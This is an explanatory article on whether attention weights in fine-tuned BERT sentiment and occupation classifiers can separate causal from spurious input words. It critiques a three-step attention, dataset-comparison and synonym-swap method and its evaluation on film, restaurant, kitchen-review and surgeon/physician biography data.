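# Using attention weights to tell causal from spurious input words in fine-tuned transformers

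## What it means to call a word causal, spurious or uninformative

A text classifier sorts pieces of writing into fixed categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative. Engineers often build one by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model that has learned general patterns from a large body of text and training it further on labelled examples of the task. The resulting classifier can be accurate for bad reasons. If most of the training reviews that mention Steven Spielberg are favourable, the model may learn to treat his name as evidence of a positive review, and then misclassify unfavourable reviews of his films. Researchers have tried to find such words using the model's attention weights, which are numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. They developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2023, on models that are small by today's standards, and several studies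 from 2025 and 2026 have returned to the same questions.

### A sentiment classifier and one sentence

Much of this work uses BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model by masking 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and having it predict them from the text on both sides. The smaller of their two versions has 110 million parameters. To turn BERT into a sentiment classifier, researchers add a single output layer, with a set of weights for each label, and then adjust all the parameters on labelled reviews. This takes at most a few hours on a single specialised processor.

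*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Spielberg is a good director." A fine-tuned model that labels this sentence positive is right, but it may have relied on "good", on "Spielberg" or on both, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

BERT places a special token, [CLS], in front of every input, and the output layer receives only the final vector at that position. Any information the classifier uses from "good" or "Spielberg" must therefore reach the [CLS] position first. BERT follows the transformer design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In this design, self-attention moves content between positions, while the feed-forward part of each layer works on every position separately. This is why researchers are interested in what [CLS]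 attends to. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that the [CLS] vector discards useful context held in other tokens and intermediate layers.

### How to read an attention weight

An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. To compute its output for [CLS], the head takes the dot product of the [CLS] query with each key and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

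Suppose queries and keys have four entries, the query of [CLS] is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the key of "Spielberg" is (1, 1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, and dividing by √4 gives a score of 2. The table continues the calculation for the whole sentence, using invented numbers and omitting the full stop. For brevity, the "push" column reduces each value vector to one number, which is how far that vector, at full weight, would move the classifier toward "positive".

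| Token | Dot product | Score | *e* to the score | Attention weight | Push | Weight × push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Spielberg | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.27 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| director | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

"Spielberg" has the largest attention weight here, but "good" contributes twelve times as much to the outcome because its value vector carries more of what the classifier uses. An attention weight is a word's share in a mixture of value vectors. Researchers have long disputed whether it is still a usable sign of influence.

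A real model also has many such weights for each word. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single sentence yields 144 weights from [CLS] to "good", and "the attention on a word" is a selection or average of them. In the upper layers, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information from neighbouring words. Each layer also adds a position's old vector to its new one, and the attention weights don't measure that contribution. In GPT-type models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a special token at the front would receive no information from the sentence.

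### Three classes of word

A causal token is a word that helps determine the correct label, such as "good" in the sentence about Spielberg. Many papers call such tokens "genuine" instead. A spurious token, or shortcut, is a word that correlates with the label in the training data without determining it, such as "Spielberg". An uninformative token, which would usually include "is", "a" and "director", neither determines the label nor affects the model's prediction.

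This vocabulary has been fairly stable. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, already used Spielberg's name as their example. They called the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. Two human annotators made that judgement and agreed on about 96% of the words. Wang and Culotta also studied toxic comment detection, where the names of certain ethnic groups correlate with the "toxic" label because people harass those groups, not because the names are toxic. *CAT* (2025) divides the factors in an artificial task about cancer risk in the same way, into causal, spurious and irrelevant.

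The definitions overlap, however, because "spurious" describes the training data, while "uninformative" partly describes the model. If a director's name correlates with the label but the model ignores it, the name is both spurious and uninformative. The problem comes from the use of "causal" in two senses in this literature.

### Two things that "causal" can mean

A word determines the true label if replacing it, and leaving the rest of the sentence alone, would lead a careful reader to label the sentence differently. It affects the model's prediction if the same replacement would change the classifier's output. All four combinations of these properties occur.

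| | Changing the word changes the prediction | Changing the word leaves the prediction as it was |
|---|---|---|
| **The word helps determine the true label** | "good" in "Spielberg is a good director.", for a model that relies on words of praise | "good" in "Really good movie", for a model that gives "good" little weight and answers "negative" |
| **The word does not determine the true label** | "Spielberg" in the same sentence about the director, for a model that has learned the shortcut | "a" in that sentence |

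The "Really good movie" case is a real one from *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020). In the paper's data, "film" was associated with high ratings and "movie" with low ones. The original classifier had one coefficient per word. It gave "movie" a coefficient of −0.236 and "good" only a small positive one, and it labelled the review negative. Deleting "good" could not have changed that label, even though the word determines the review's meaning.

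The cell with "Spielberg" is the confusing one, because a spurious word that the model relies on does cause the prediction, in the ordinary sense that changing the word changes the output. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) and *CausaLM* (2020) both use "causal effect" for an effect on the classifier's output, and by that standard "Spielberg" and "good" can be equally causal. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. One of the words behind its predictions was "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which belonged to the atheism class.

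A model does not necessarily use every spurious correlation in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether two fine-tuned models, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, causally use label-correlated features found in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Both models used six of the features, and BERT alone used three more, all associated with the "contradiction" label. Those three correlations existed in the training data, but the tests did not verify that RoBERTa used them, so a list of spurious features drawn from the data alone would have misdescribed that model.

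Both kinds of effect also come in degrees. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, represent a text as a pair (X, T), where T is 1 if the word of interest is present and 0 if not, and X is everything else. The true effect of the word is the average of Y(X, 1) − Y(X, 0), where Y is the correct label. The learned effect is the average of f(X, 1) − f(X, 0), where f is the model's output. For "Spielberg" the true effect is about zero, so any learned effect is a fault. Their own example is a rating such as "8/10" in a film review, which can mislead the model when the text is plainly negative but is a useful hint about the writer's opinion when the text is ambiguous. They therefore want the learned effect to match the true one, which may not be zero.

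Negation illustrates the same point more clearly. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates the probability of necessity, the chance that the label would change if the word were different, from the probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the word to a text without it would produce the label. The film title "Titanic" scores near zero on both. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, and Joshi and colleagues call it spurious for that reason, though even a human reader needs it. Under the definition of a causal token given above, "not" is causal, and the fault to look for is a model that predicts "negative" whenever the word occurs. Even "Titanic" can be causal in some contexts, such as a review that praises another film by saying it is as good as *Titanic*.

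### Why attention cannot sort the words

A head computes its attention weights from the input and the model's parameters. It does not use the sentence's correct label, or what that label would have been with a different word. So attention weights can at best be evidence about what influences the model's prediction. If a model relies on both "good" and "Spielberg", a perfect reading of its attention would identify both words without showing which one is spurious.

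Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that correlations with the training labels cannot establish whether a word is causal or spurious. Half of the reviews it generates are about pizza and half about sushi, and α sets how strongly pizza is correlated with praise. A review is positive and about pizza with probability (1 + α)/4, and negative and about pizza with probability (1 − α)/4, so the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6 that share is 80%, although replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a label. A word that does affect the label can also be uncorrelated with it. If half of the positive and half of the negative reviews use a negated verb, "delicious" appears as often in complaints ("wasn't delicious") as in praise, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the label. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful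 definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the domain.

Every method that starts from attention therefore needs other information to separate causal from spurious words. Wang, Yang and colleagues, for instance, compare a word's importance across datasets and then test synonyms. Wang and Culotta, who did not use attention weights to pick their words, looked for pairs of sentences with similar contexts and different words. A positive sentence that begins "it's refreshing to see a movie" had a negative partner with "rare" in place of "refreshing", whereas "under the direction of spielberg" and "under the direction of kevin" were both positive. Because good matches are often missing, they trained a second classifier on 200 to 300 hand-labelled words, with match quality among its features. Its scores for telling genuine from spurious words ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, where guessing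 gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. Such outside information can also contain errors, separate from any in the attention weights.

### Other ways to score a word

Attention is one of several methods used for attribution, which means scoring each input token for its contribution to the model's output. All of these methods concern the model's prediction, not the true label.

Gradient scores measure how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent a word change slightly. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) took the size of the derivative for each entry of a word's vector. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a common next step, which is to combine the derivatives into one score per word, either by taking the square root of the sum of their squares or by multiplying each derivative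 by its vector entry and adding the products. These scores can mislead. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had high scores only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank input, usually a vector of zeros for text, to the real one, then multiplies the average by the change in the input. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends. The paper gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that *x* does not matter. But the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2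 gives 1, the full change in the output.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of a text with random words missing and records the classifier's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the words' scores. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even near that text, no linear model will describe it well.

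Word removal, the most direct of the four, involves deleting the word, running the model again and comparing the results. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored a word by the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. A negative score means that the model does better without the word; "revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one performance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines influence in terms of removal, and notes that accurate methods of this kind often require a lot of computation. Attention weights require almost no extra computation, since the model already produces them.

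### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains why it is a mistake to prefer the method whose words look more sensible when two of these methods disagree. The paper distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. If a model has learned to treat "Spielberg" as praise, a faithful attribution has to give that name a high score, even though the result looks odd. An attribution that highlights only "good" would be plausible but false. Researchers who grade attribution methods by their agreement with human highlights will therefore mark a method down when it detects a shortcut. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or correct labels.

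The remaining tests mostly work by erasure. Researchers delete the highest-scoring words and expect the prediction to change, or keep only those words and expect it to stay the same. These tests favor methods that score words by removing them. Sundararajan and colleagues also warned, writing about altered images, that a model's output may drop simply because it never saw such an input in training. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that researchers could always find some input on which a given method fails, so they proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

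That is still roughly the position. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

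## Film, restaurant and kitchen reviews: a three-step method

Wang and colleagues developed a method that ranks the words a classifier probably uses as shortcuts. The method uses lists of synonyms and a second set of reviews instead of Wang and Culotta's hand-labelled words. The researchers score words by attention (step 1), compare the scores on two kinds of review (step 2), and replace the remaining suspected shortcuts with synonyms to see whether the model's accuracy changes (step 3).

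They tested the three-step method on two sentiment classifiers, both fine-tuned from BERT. They trained the first on the 67,349 training sentences of SST-2, which come from film reviews and are labelled positive or negative. They ran it on those same sentences, because the SST-2 test set is small, and on Yelp restaurant reviews. They did not train a model on Yelp, so the Yelp results show how a film-review classifier handles restaurant reviews. They trained the second classifier on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products and ran it on 10,000 other kitchen reviews and 10,000 electronics reviews.

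### Step 1: scoring words by attention

Wang and colleagues used the last layer's attention weights from [CLS], the position that feeds the classifier's output layer. They averaged each word's weight over the heads. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they added up the pieces' weights. They chose attention because it is simple and fast to compute, and later tried integrated gradients instead for comparison.

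Next, they multiplied the weight by the probability of the label the model predicted, and added a minus sign if that label was "negative". A word therefore gets a high score if [CLS] attends to it in reviews that the model labels positive with high probability, and a score below zero if [CLS] attends to it in reviews that the model labels negative.

This example uses "Spielberg is a good director." again but assumes, for simplicity, that the last layer has two heads instead of 12. One head gives "Spielberg" a weight of 0.45 and "good" a weight of 0.27, as in the earlier calculation, and the other gives them weights of 0.15 and 0.53. The average weights are 0.30 for "Spielberg" and 0.40 for "good". If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "positive", their signed scores are 0.27 and 0.36.

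The model labels a second review, "Spielberg made a bad film.", negative with a probability of 0.8. If "Spielberg" has an average weight of 0.10 in this review and "bad" has 0.40, their signed scores are −0.08 and −0.32. The table treats the two reviews as the whole dataset. It shows each word's average score over its occurrences, that average divided by the sum of all the averages (0.1525), and the natural log of the result. All the numbers are invented, and the table leaves out [CLS] and the full stops.

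| Word | Score in the positive review | Score in the negative review | Average | Average ÷ sum | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.36 | | 0.36 | 2.36 | 0.86 |
| Spielberg | 0.27 | −0.08 | 0.095 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| director | 0.09 | | 0.09 | 0.59 | −0.53 |
| is | 0.045 | | 0.045 | 0.30 | −1.22 |
| a | 0.045 | −0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.02 | −4.11 |
| made | | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.26 | undefined |
| film | | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.52 | undefined |
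| bad | | −0.32 | −0.32 | −2.10 | undefined |

In a real dataset with thousands of different words, most of the ratios would be tiny. Wang and colleagues took logs so that the computer would not round the ratios to zero.

The minus signs push neutral words toward the bottom of the list. For example, "a" gets about as much attention in the negative review as in the positive one, so its two scores nearly cancel. This works only if the model's predictions are balanced. Suppose a word always has the attention weight *w*, the model's confidence is always *p*, and the model labels a share *q* of the reviews containing the word as positive. The word's average score is then *wp*(2*q* − 1), which is zero if *q* is 50% but 0.6*wp* if *q* is 80%, even if the word has no influence on the label. Unbalanced predictions might explain why "is" comes third in the published list of important Yelp words, after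 "Awesome" and "Definitely".

### The penalty for rare words

Wang and colleagues noticed that some rare words had very high scores by chance. To correct for this, they subtracted λ/log(1 + *c*) from each log score, where *c* is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose "good" occurs 1,000 times with an average score of 0.1, and "Spielburg", a misspelling of the director's name, occurs once with a score of 0.5. The next table uses λ = 8 and omits the division by the sum of the averages, which would shift both log scores by the same amount.

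| Word | Occurrences | Average | Log of average | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1,000 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.16 | −3.46 |
| Spielburg | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 11.54 | −12.23 |

The misspelling ranks ahead before the penalty is applied and far behind afterward. A word that occurs once would need an average score about 32,000 times as high to match a word that occurs 1,000 times, so the penalty more or less excludes it. A word that occurs ten times would need a score about nine times as high. The penalty makes little difference among common words, since it falls only from 1.16 to 0.87 between 1,000 and 10,000 occurrences.

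The choice of λ affects the list somewhat more than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues compared the top 50 words for λ = 4, 6, 8 and 10. The overlap between pairs of lists ranged from 0.56 to 0.92, and they concluded that the method is not very sensitive to λ. That seems fair for neighbouring values, since the lists for 8 and 10 share 46 of their 50 words. But the lists for 4 and 10 share only 28, so a user who chose 4 instead of 10 would begin step 2 with 22 different words.

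It is also unclear whether a search for shortcuts should penalise rare words at all. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) penalised frequent words instead. They wanted to protect public text by adding spurious words to it, so that a model fine-tuned on the text would perform badly on ordinary data. They scored each candidate word by the strength of its statistical association with one label, minus a penalty that grows with the word's frequency. They reasoned that in film reviews both "good" and "Nolan" go with the positive label, but "Nolan" is much rarer. They also wanted a method that, unlike the attention scores of Wang and colleagues, did not depend on any particular model.

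Java and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama models did worse on clean test data after fine-tuning on the altered text than with no fine-tuning. This shows that such words can become shortcuts, but not that they were shortcuts at their original frequency, because Java and colleagues had inserted them throughout the training data. Attention averaged over three occurrences of a word is unreliable, but the model may still have learned a shortcut from a director's name that occurs in three reviews. Wang and colleagues' method will usually miss that name.

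### Two gaps in the published formulas

The paper's text and pseudocode give different ways to average the scores. In the text, Wang and colleagues divide the sum of a word's signed scores by the number of word positions in the whole dataset. In the pseudocode, they divide it by the number of times the word occurs, as in the tables above.

This changes the ranking a great deal. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 positions and the scores of "good" add up to 100. Under the formula in the text, "good" gets 0.001 and "Spielburg" gets 0.000005, so the common word is ahead by a factor of 200 before any penalty. Under the pseudocode, the rare word is ahead by a factor of five. Wang and colleagues probably averaged over occurrences, as in the pseudocode. They introduced the penalty because rare words were scoring too high, and the words at the top of their SST-2 list include "impeccable" and "exhilarating",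 which are unlikely to be among the most frequent words in film reviews.

The other gap is that the published formula takes a log, which is undefined for negative numbers. "Bad" is clearly a causal token, but its average in the first table is below zero, so the formula gives it no score. If the sum of all the averages were negative, "bad" would have a score and "good" would not.

The published lists suggest that this may have affected the results. The seven words the paper names from the top of the SST-2 list are all words of praise: "terrific", "impeccable", "exhilarating", "refreshingly", "irresistible", "heartfelt" and "thought-provoking". The Yelp list is similar, apart from "is". We would expect such lists if words with negative averages had dropped out. But the paper's diagram of the method includes "bad" and "horrible" among the important words, and its final list of SST-2 shortcuts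 includes "recycled" and "sitcom", which seem more likely to occur in complaints. Removing the minus sign before taking the log, or making a separate list for each label, would keep words with negative averages in the ranking. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with the problem.

### Step 2: comparing two kinds of review

Both causal and spurious tokens can score highly in step 1. Wang and colleagues assumed that causal tokens tend to matter in many kinds of review, while spurious tokens tend to matter in only one. For example, "good" should be important in both film and restaurant reviews, but "Spielberg" is unlikely to help classify a restaurant review.

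They therefore ran the same model on two datasets and computed a score for every word in each. They rescaled each dataset's scores to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Then they subtracted one set of scores from the other and marked the words with the largest differences as suspected spurious words, as in this invented example.

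| Word | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Film minus restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| ambitious | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| good | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| delicious | 0.30 | 0.92 | −0.62 |

Step 2 removes "good" from the list of suspects for film reviews and moves "Spielberg" to the top. To find suspects for restaurant reviews, Wang and colleagues subtracted in the other direction, which would put "delicious" first. But "delicious" is a causal token. It ranks high because it praises food, which makes it important in restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews. "Ambitious" has the same problem in film reviews. Step 2 measures whether a word is specific to one kind of review, and words of praise can be as specific as names.

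The penalty is also undefined for words missing from one dataset. If "Spielberg" never occurs in the restaurant reviews, *c* is 0, so log(1 + *c*) is also 0 and the penalty requires division by zero. Giving missing words the lowest possible score would avoid this, but it would produce a large difference for any word that scores well in one dataset and is absent from the other. Step 2 would then partly compare the datasets' vocabularies.

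The method can also miss shortcuts that both datasets contain. *UNMASK* objects that the comparison assumes the pattern is absent from at least one dataset, which is rarely true if the bias comes from collecting and labelling both datasets the same way. The kitchen and electronics reviews both come from Amazon. "Bought" and "Arrived" rank near the top of the important kitchen words, and customers presumably use them in electronics reviews too. If the model used "Arrived" as a shortcut in both datasets, the subtraction would remove it from the suspected shortcuts along with "good".

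The Yelp results are harder to interpret because the classifier had learned from film reviews. The published Yelp shortcuts include "bartenders", "patio", "burgers" and "pancakes". SST-2 probably contains too few sentences about patios for the classifier to have learned a correlation between the word and a label. The classifier might generally associate patios with pleasant experiences because of BERT's original training. Or "patio" might have a high score only because it appears in reviews that the classifier labels positive for other reasons, which would make it an uninformative token.

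### Step 3: swapping words for synonyms

To separate "delicious" from the real shortcuts, Wang and colleagues changed the reviews and measured how the model's accuracy changed. If a reviewer writes "tasty" instead of "delicious", the meaning is almost the same, and a model that has learned to recognize praise should still label the review positive. Replacing a shortcut with a similar word should change the label more often, because the model may have learned a correlation with that one word.

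For each suspect, they searched for synonyms in existing word vectors that had been adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms apart. They accepted words whose cosine similarity to the suspect was above 0.5 (vectors pointing in the same direction score 1). They also searched WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and DBpedia, a database of facts. They then copied every sentence containing the suspect once for each synonym, replaced the suspect with that synonym, and compared the model's accuracy on the original and altered sentences. If the difference was smaller than a threshold, δ, they took the suspect off the list.

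In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a reviewer had hoped a kitchen product would keep home-made bread fresh, but it let in moisture and the bread went stale or mouldy. The model correctly labelled the review negative. When they replaced the first "bread" with "loaf", the model changed its label to positive, although the complaint was still there, so they listed "bread" as a shortcut. In another example, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" in a favourable review of a remote control changed the label from positive to negative.

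Single examples like these are weak evidence. The altered review contains the ungrammatical phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", which might have changed the label by itself. Accuracy over many sentences is more informative, but it can hide changes in the model's predictions. In the paper's diagram, the model wrongly labels a review positive when it says that Spielberg is a great storyteller who failed this time. With "Lee" or "Scott" in place of "Spielberg", the model correctly labels it negative. So replacing a shortcut can raise accuracy as well as lower it. If a swap corrects five errors in 100 sentences and introduces five new ones, ten predictions have changed but the accuracy is the same, and the method drops the word from the list. Counting the changed predictions would avoid this problem.

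The SST-2 baseline also has a problem. Wang and colleagues scored words on the sentences they had used to train the classifier, and their description implies that they used the same sentences for the swaps. A model tends to do better on its training sentences than on new ones, and every altered sentence is new, so some of the fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with the replaced word. The Yelp and kitchen reviews don't have this problem, because neither classifier had trained on them.

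### How good the synonyms are

Step 3 depends on replacements that preserve the sentence's meaning. Much of the evidence about such replacements comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which a program looks for small changes to a text that make a classifier fail. Wang and colleagues took their similarity threshold of 0.5 from one of these programs, TextFooler, which uses the same adjusted word vectors.

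In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that TextFooler had replaced in news articles and used WordNet to check which of each word's 30 nearest neighbours were synonyms. On average, the 30 included 0.22 synonyms for the sense used in the article, 1.01 synonyms for another sense, and 1.55 different forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense. The other 27 or so were mostly unrelated. A similarity threshold would remove some of the unrelated words, and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement, so these figures probably make step 3 look worse than it is.

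Taking synonyms directly from WordNet does not solve the problem, because many words have several senses. Chiang and Lee give the example of "I highly recommend it", where "commend" would preserve the meaning but WordNet also lists "urge". Of the 26,600 replacements they examined from an attack that uses WordNet, about 20% matched the sense of the original word and 75% belonged to a different sense.

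Human readers did not rate the replacements much more favourably. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) paid workers to rate, from 1 to 7, whether replacements preserved the meaning. Only 22% of TextFooler's word pairs averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"), or 24% when the workers saw the surrounding text. TextFooler keeps swaps that help change the model's prediction, so synonyms chosen without regard to the prediction might have scored higher. Even so, a threshold of 0.5 seems low. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes a similar study of word pairs, after which the researchers set their threshold at 0.9.

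Bad synonyms could cause step 3 to mistake a causal word for a shortcut. Suppose the list of replacements for "delicious" includes "edible". A review that calls the food edible is no longer clearly positive, so the model's accuracy against the original label would probably fall. "Delicious" would then stay on the list of shortcuts, even though the model had responded correctly to a change in meaning.

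Good synonyms can cause the opposite error. If the model has learned to associate famous directors with positive reviews, replacing "Spielberg" with "Cameron" will not change the accuracy, because both names trigger the same shortcut. The method will then drop "Spielberg" from the list as if it were a word of praise. This is a realistic concern because BERT may represent similar names similarly. A shortcut that covers a whole group of words is likely to do more damage than one that depends on a single word, yet step 3 is less likely to detect it.

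Step 3 assumes that the model does not need one particular word of praise, and this has some support. *UNMASK* tested sentiment words that correlated strongly with a label in SST-2 and in IMDB, another collection of film reviews. A large language model rewrote the sentences to remove the word while preserving the meaning. On average, the probability that BERT gave to the associated label fell by less than 0.003 on SST-2 and by about 0.007 on IMDB. The researchers found no significant dependence on any of the five SST-2 features or eight IMDB features that they could test. This suggests that BERT does not need a particular word of praise, but not that it ignores praise, because the rewritten sentences still expressed the same opinion. The test used only one training run of one model, and careful rewriting by a language model probably preserves meaning better than the automatic synonyms that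 Wang and colleagues used.

### Checking the lists with human annotators

Nobody had a list of the shortcuts these classifiers used, so Wang and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to judge the words. Each annotator saw a word and several sentences containing it, and answered whether the word determined the sentiment in most of them. A "no" meant that the word was a shortcut.

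Three annotators judged each word, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement). To check whether five sample sentences were enough, Wang and colleagues showed annotators every sentence that contained each of 25 words. The answers matched the earlier ones 84% of the time.

The next table gives the precision after each step, which is the share of words at the top of the list that the annotators considered shortcuts.

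| Reviews | Step | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| | 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| | 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Attention on its own was a poor guide to shortcuts in film reviews. Only one of the 50 highest-scoring words was a shortcut, according to the annotators. Comparing film reviews with restaurant reviews in step 2 raised this to two, and the synonym swaps in step 3 raised it to 16. Many film-specific words in SST-2 are words of praise or criticism, which would explain why step 2 removed few of them. But even after step 3, 34 of the 50 supposed shortcuts were words that annotators thought did determine the sentiment. Poor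 synonyms may be part of the reason these words were still on the list. Deleting all 50 from the training data would mostly remove useful words.

The kitchen reviews gave very different results. The annotators judged 39 of the top 50 words to be shortcuts after step 1 and all 50 after step 2, so step 3 could not improve the result. The words with the highest attention scores already included "utensils", "thermometer" and the brand names "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". Electronics reviews seldom mention these things, which made the comparison in step 2 easy. On Yelp, steps 2 and 3 both helped, raising the number of shortcuts in the top 50 from 9 to 15 and then to 28.

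These figures are less impressive than they look, because the annotators judged whether a word determines the sentiment without knowing whether the model used it. Most words don't determine the sentiment of a review, and any such word, like "table", counts as a success in this test. Annotators would probably say "no" to nearly all of 50 ordinary nouns drawn at random from the kitchen reviews, and the precision would be close to 1. So a rise in precision could mean that the later steps had found more shortcuts, or that they had moved down the list to words that the model hardly uses.

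Wang and colleagues reported the average importance of the words that annotators accepted, on the 0 to 1 scale from step 2. For the top 50 in SST-2 it fell from 0.96 after step 1 to 0.85 after step 3, and for Yelp it fell from 0.95 to 0.87. In the kitchen reviews it stayed at 0.95. A small drop can reflect a large difference in attention because the scale is logarithmic, and its lowest point depends on the penalty for rare words. If the original scores covered a range of 20, a drop from 0.96 to 0.85 would be a difference of 2.2. For two equally common words, that means a ninth of the average signed attention. Even a high score would not prove that the model used the word. The synonym swaps are the only part of the method that tests this by changing the input.

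The annotators' answers can be questionable too. They accepted "cannot" as a shortcut in the Yelp reviews, but it is a causal token in a phrase such as "cannot recommend", where it reverses the meaning. "Recycled", from the SST-2 list, is a criticism if it describes a plot. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that these judgements are subjective and can depend on context, and that methods for interpreting models may not accurately reflect how a model works. For a test that relied less on annotators, they used biographies of surgeons and physicians, for which earlier researchers had already listed gendered words that the classifier ought to ignore.

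## Surgeon or physician: known gender words, and what happens when words are removed

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. It removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) used only the biographies of surgeons and other physicians, because the two groups' biographies use similar words and more than 80% of the surgeons are men. It discarded nine in ten biographies of female surgeons and of male physicians, leaving 17,629 for training, 2,519 for validation and 5,037 for testing.

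### A partial answer key

The cut makes gender a very good predictor of the label. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, 14.6% of the surgeons are women. The table applies that share to 1,000 surgeons and adds 3,400 physicians, half of them women. Apart from the 14.6%, these numbers are invented. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that labels every man a surgeon and every woman a physician.

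| | Male surgeons | Female surgeons | Male physicians | Female physicians | Accuracy from gender alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 854 | 146 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 58% |
| After the cut | 854 | 15 | 170 | 1,700 | 93% |

Changing "she" to "he" in a biography doesn't change the person's occupation, so researchers know before they look at the model that the gender words are spurious. There is also evidence that models use them. Pruthi and colleagues' version of BERT was 97.2% accurate with the gender words and 95.0% without them. In the review data, no words were known in advance to be spurious or causal. In the biographies, only some of the spurious words are known, and none of the causal ones.

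### Six of the top ten

Wang and colleagues used a list of 12 gender words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "himself", "herself", "mr", "ms", "mr.", "mrs." and "ms.". The ten words their method ranked highest were "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he", "reviews", "been", "favorite", "his" and "practices". Six of these ten are on the list, and nine of the 12 gender words were in the top 50. This is far better than chance, because if the biographies contained 5,000 different words, a random selection of 50 would include a gender word only about once in eight tries.

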